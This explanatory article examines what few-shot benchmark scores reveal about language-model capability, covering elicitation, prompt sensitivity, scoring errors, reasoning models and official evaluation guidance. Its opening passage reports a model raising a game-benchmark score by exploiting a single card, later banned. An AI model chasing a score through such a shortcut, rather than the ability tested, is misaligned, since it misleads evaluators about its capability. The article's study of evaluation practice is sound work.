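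Epoch AI also introduced a better measure of learning. A model does one run with eight practice games and two scored games, and another with only the two scored games. The learning score is the difference between its best scored game in each run. At the time of the audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. The problems the auditors raised can't fully explain the earlier failure, since later models learned under much the same conditions.

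High scores alone would not have shown this. When GPT-6 Astra's score jumped in September, the model was exploiting a card that avoids much of the difficulty of fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card but not to its full effect, and the best human player had also relied on it. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the test would depend less on a single trick. A stronger model can also start out better at a game without learning any more from practice, which is how Epoch AI explained the modest rise in scores over the year before July. The gain for Opus 5.5 is better evidence of learning because it comes from comparing the same model with and without practice.

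## What a few-shot score shows about capability

A single few-shot score records how often a model was right with one particular prompt. A claim about capability describes what the model can do under a stated kind and amount of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools or training an evaluator uses to bring out its abilities. Inferring capability from the score can go wrong in two directions.

### Two errors

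Let E be the set of elicitation methods that an evaluator is prepared to count, and let s(e) be the model's accuracy under method e. Its capability on the task is the best of those accuracies:

C = max s(e), over all e in E.

A few-shot score is s(e) for one method e in E. Apart from luck, the model's capability C can't be lower than that score, but it can be much higher. Taking a score of 29% as the model's limit assumes that no other method in E would do better, and a single few-shot run is little evidence of that. For example, GPT-3.5 could not identify City 50337 from 200 examples in a prompt, but it often could after Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned it.

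The set E also needs a boundary. If E included unlimited training examples, a network could learn a huge range of tasks, and C would describe the training more than the model. A company choosing a model for a product might include only a well-written prompt in E, while an evaluator worried about misuse might include anything a skilled attacker could do in a month. People who disagree about whether a model "can" do something may agree on every score and differ only about E, as Epoch AI and its auditors did over how much help a model should get with its notes.

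The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability when its high score came from something else. The examples may only have fixed the format of its answers, which can raise a score without adding knowledge. The model may also have copied the label of the most similar example, or been trained on the test questions. In these last two cases, the score overstates how well the model would do on new items, so it is not a safe lower bound on C.

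Errors in scoring software can make examples seem more helpful than they are. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports such an error in widely used software for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The software took the last number in a model's output as its answer, but models that had seen no examples often put the answer in a marked box, where the software could miss it. Examples therefore seemed to improve the models' mathematics when they mostly made the answers easier to find. Two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, still gained from examples after the researchers corrected the scoring, so some of the benefit was real for weaker models.

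### The case for few-shot scores

Few-shot tests need only a handful of solved examples and no training run. They also let an evaluator give every model the same prompt. Examples are often the most practical way to pose a task to a base model, which might continue a bare question with more questions.

A base model's few-shot scores also partly indicate how it will perform after instruction tuning. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models, working mainly with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared the tuned models, prompted without examples, with base models prompted with examples. The two kinds of model tended to do well on the same tasks, and the correlation was statistically significant. It persisted when the researchers made the prompts more complicated or translated them into Scottish Gaelic.

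Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what a tuned model can do, just as it limits the base model. The correlation between base and tuned scores doesn't establish this alone, because they used Spearman's measure, which compares only the order of the scores. If a base model scored 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on four tasks and its tuned version scored 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though tuning added 40 points to every score. The correlation could also arise because some tasks are easier for any model.

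The study's more direct evidence comes from six BIG-Bench tasks unlike those in the tuning data. The tuned models did not beat chance on any task where the base models had failed to beat it with examples. But six tasks are few, and the models were Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, without the long reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The study supports using few-shot scores to predict which tasks a tuned model will do well on, but gives much weaker support for treating those scores as a limit on what the tuned model can do.

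Developers still use few-shot prompts to test base models, but no longer for everything. According to the November technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), scores on reasoning tests were particularly sensitive to the examples in the prompt. Longer worked solutions generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On harder problems, examples could restrict how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out, sampled many answers and checked whether any was right. This suited some base models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse without examples. The same prompt may therefore not bring out the same share of each model's ability.

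### One prompt among many

Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders, and a few-shot score usually comes from one of them. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, 2021) found that order alone could make the difference between near-record accuracy and random guessing. This happened in models of every size they tested, and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another. In *OptiSeq* (2025), rearranging three examples changed accuracy by about 12 percentage points when models generated sequences of software commands and by about 17 when they classified text. *Order Matters* (2025) cites other studies in which order mattered about as much as the choice of examples.

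The number of examples matters too, and no number suits every model. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort the same 200 news articles into four categories. The table shows the models' F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
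| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

An evaluator who tested only with two examples would rank Llama 3.1 8B far above Llama 3.3 70B, and one who tested with none would conclude the reverse. This was a small study of a single easy task, and its design may explain part of the pattern. Prompts with one, two or three examples can't illustrate all four categories, which might have pulled some models towards the categories they saw. That wouldn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B did so much worse with eight examples than with five.

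Dwivedi and Soni also found that their first scoring program missed category names that Llama 3.3 70B wrote in an unexpected form. Correcting the program raised the model's scores by up to 206%. The table shows the corrected scores. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) likewise report that too many examples made some models worse at classifying software requirements.

Researchers can avoid a bad prompt by trying several and keeping the best, but this uses extra labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguish "tuned" few-shot learning, in which researchers choose the prompt using many additional labelled examples, from "true" few-shot learning, in which they have only the few examples. They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on recalling facts such as where Dante was born. For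 each kind of fact, they had about 12 candidate prompts and five examples.

To choose a prompt without extra data, Perez and colleagues hid each of five examples in turn and measured how much probability the model gave to the hidden example's answer after seeing the other four. They also tried predicting each example from the ones before it. Prompts chosen by either method scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt, and only a little above a randomly chosen one. For GPT-3, hiding examples in turn found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. They conclude that earlier work had greatly overestimated how well models learn from a few examples.

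This criticism applies more to claims about learning than to claims about capability. The hundreds of solved cases used to choose a prompt count against the claim that a model can learn a task from five examples. But if the claim is only that the model can do the task, finding a good prompt is part of eliciting that ability, and a poor prompt makes the test worse.

The evaluator has to measure the final score on items that were not used to choose the prompt. Suppose 12 prompts each have a true accuracy of 30%, and an evaluator tries them all on 200 items. Each measured score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If those variations were independent, the best of the 12 would score about 35% on average, with the extra 5 points due to chance.

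### Tuned models and reasoning models

Instruction tuning can make a model worse at few-shot tasks. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, compared the base and tuned versions of 18 open models on 21 language tasks, with examples in the prompt. The base version scored higher in half of the 18 pairs. They also made models in between by mixing the two sets of weights:

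W = W_base + λ(W_tuned − W_base).

λ is 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned one. All 18 models did best with λ below 1, often at 0.5 to 0.6. With λ at 0.5, Llama 3 8B scored 61.9, compared with 59.4 for the base version and 58.3 for the tuned one. But the mixture's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of open-ended requests was 15.8 percentage points below the tuned model's. For the newer Llama 3.3 70B, mixing raised the few-shot score by 1.4 points over the tuned version and lowered the win rate by only 0.9.

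İrsoy and colleagues picked the best of nine values of λ using the same tasks on which they reported the gain, so luck may account for part of the smaller improvements. But half the tuned models scored below their own base versions, and that comparison did not involve choosing λ. A tuned model's few-shot score can therefore understate what it learned in pretraining.

For reasoning models, the examples themselves may be the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model of the same name, says that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and advises users to describe the problem and the output format instead. The paper gives no figures with that statement, but other researchers have since measured the effect.

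In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For each question, they found similar solved problems with long, high-quality reasoning to use as examples. Adding one example lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and adding three lowered it by up to 35%. Accuracy on GPQA fell by 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. AIME has only 30 problems, so a single model's result could be off by several points, but all five models got worse on both tests.

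The models copied steps from examples that only looked similar and failed to transfer methods that would have worked. One problem was to find ways to choose chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The example listed forbidden pairs of neighbours. The model should have borrowed the method of listing what was forbidden, but it copied the restriction on pairs and so solved a different problem.

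The researchers then had a model compare the example with the new problem, write down which ideas carried over, and solve the problem without the example in view. GPT-4.1's score on AIME rose to 48%, from 34% with no examples. Some of the gain may come from the additional computation, although the procedure also beat other methods that use more computation on each answer. The examples therefore contained useful information, even though ordinary few-shot prompting with them had made performance worse.

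Few-shot examples can lower the accuracy of both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On one reasoning test in *Absurd World* (2026), examples reduced the accuracy of a later version of DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on which of seven sets of rules applied. Under one of those sets, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a non-reasoning model, fell from 89% to 67%.

Two studies found that examples helped reasoning models. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 30 examples raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at placing Amazon reviews on a five-level scale from 76.8% to 91.3%. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that several smaller versions of R1 got their best scores on AIME 2024 with a single example, and that further examples rarely helped and often did harm. The 32-billion-parameter version's score rose by 467% with one example, which is possible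 only if it started below 18%, so the gain may mostly reflect a poor baseline.

The review result is easier to reconcile with DeepSeek's warning. The boundary between four and five stars is a convention that a model can't work out by reasoning, so examples give it information it lacks. On a competition problem, a strong reasoning model may already have a suitable method, and an example can steer it towards a worse one. If this is right, examples should still help a reasoning model with latent rules it has not internalised, provided it uses the examples to find the rule and doesn't just imitate them.

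### Seven conditions

An evaluator can learn much more by running the same model on the same items under several conditions. The table lists seven conditions, most of which come from experiments described earlier.

| Condition | What the evaluator does | What the result helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Describes the task without giving examples or the rule | What the model can do from the description alone |
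| Few-shot | Adds a few solved examples | Whether examples help, for whatever reason |
| Shuffled labels | Keeps the same inputs and outputs but pairs them at random | Whether the model uses the pairing or only the format and topic |
| More examples | Adds many more, chosen to rule out competing rules | Whether the first examples conveyed too little |
| Rule stated | Writes out the rule in the prompt | Whether the model can apply the rule once it has it |
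| Written reasoning | Lets the model reason in writing before it answers | Whether it needed more steps to find or apply the rule |
| Fine-tuned | Trains the model on solved examples and tests it on new items | Whether changing the weights succeeds where prompts failed |

Written reasoning is worth testing with each kind of prompt, because it can raise or lower scores. On CL-bench, Dou and colleagues' test of learning from unfamiliar documents, Kimi K2 scored 5.7 points higher with reasoning than without. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found the opposite on nine tests of finding patterns in examples, where answering directly beat writing out reasoning first by 5.1 points. The gap widened as the number of examples grew. Those experiments left out reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which can't answer directly.

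Each comparison should change only one thing. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), which compares descriptions of a task with examples of it, tested Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on and off at the same effort setting. For GPT-6 Sol, it also disabled every tool that could run code. A model with such a tool could write a program to test possible rules against the examples, and its score would then measure the model and the tool together.

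If a model's score drops when the answers in its examples are shuffled, it was probably using the pairing of inputs and answers, but the inconsistency of the shuffled examples may also have made it less accurate. An unchanged score is easier to interpret. A model that gets 84% with correct examples and 83% with shuffled ones already had the ability, so its high score is no evidence that it learned the rule from the prompt. The evaluator would still have to write new items to make sure the model had not memorised the old ones.

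### Reading the scores

Suppose a test has 200 questions with four options each, and every answer depends on the same latent rule. A model scores 27% zero-shot, 29% with five examples and 81% when the prompt states the rule. The margin of error on the few-shot score, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 200) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 35%, a range that includes both the zero-shot score and the 25% expected from guessing. The few-shot score therefore gives no good reason to think that the examples helped, or that the model did better than chance.

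The score of 81% shows that the model could read the questions, answer in a valid form and apply the rule. Its failure was therefore in inferring the rule from these five examples. GPT-5 showed a milder version of this pattern in Gupta and colleagues' tests, where it did much better once the prompt described the kind of machine.

The evaluator could then look for the reason. If 50 well-chosen examples raised the score to 75%, the original five were probably consistent with too many possible rules. If letting the model reason in writing raised the score as much with only the original five, those examples contained enough information, but the model needed more steps to use it. The evaluator could also ask the model to state the rule after reading the examples. If it stated the rule correctly but then answered wrongly, that would mean it had inferred the rule but not applied it.

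Because both prompts use the same 200 questions, the evaluator can also count how many answers changed. If the examples corrected seven answers and spoiled three, the gain is 2 points with a margin of error of about 3. If they corrected 42 and spoiled 38, the gain is still 2 points, but the margin of error is nearly 9. In the second case, the examples clearly affected the model's answers even though the average score hardly moved.

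Suppose another model scores 30% when the prompt states the rule and 82% after fine-tuning. Under the methods tried, this model needed training to do the task, even though it did not have to work out the rule itself. Before accepting that conclusion, the evaluator should state the rule in different words, allow written reasoning and check for unreadable answers, because any of these might raise the 30% score.

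The 82% score also needs checking. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a shortcut that works on these questions. The evaluator can test for this with new questions on which the shortcut and the rule give different answers. The score also doesn't show whether training taught the model the rule or brought out one it had already internalised. An accurate report would state that the model reached 82% after training on a given number of examples, and that it did little better than chance with the prompts tried.

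### What evaluators ask for

Official guidance on such tests is recent and voluntary. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance in January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* announced a companion publication on statistical models for analysing benchmark scores.

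The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without proper elicitation, evaluators may significantly underestimate what a model can do and what malicious users could get from it. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training computation five- to twentyfold would. The institute's researchers use a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. They also record negative results.

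The fullest recent guidance comes from a group of nine countries and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, distinguishes between scoring, which should always be the same for every model, and prompting, which need not be. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that works badly for that model reveals little. The guidance asks evaluators to:

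- adjust instructions, formatting and reasoning effort to the model, and record every change, including those they discarded;
- run each item several times and report the uncertainty;
- read transcripts, especially of failed runs, for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals;
- compare early results with published scores, in case a provider is running a degraded version of the model.

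The Network also wants evaluators to divide the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80% for improving the prompt and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. This prevents the lucky choice of prompt described above, but it makes the final score less precise. A 200-item test would have only 40 to 60 items left for the final score, which raises the margin of error on a score of 29% from 6 points to between 11 and 14. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more, so an evaluator with a small test might do better to write more items.

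Neither the Network nor the AI Security Institute says how much elicitation must fail before an evaluator can declare a capability absent, and the Network explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance. The AI Security Institute lists techniques including better prompts, access to tools, choosing among several answers and having copies of a model criticise one another, none of which changes the model's weights. The model that scored 30% with the rule stated and 82% after fine-tuning might fail with all of them. An evaluator who stopped there could wrongly report that it was incapable of the task, even though anyone able to fine-tune it could bring the ability out.
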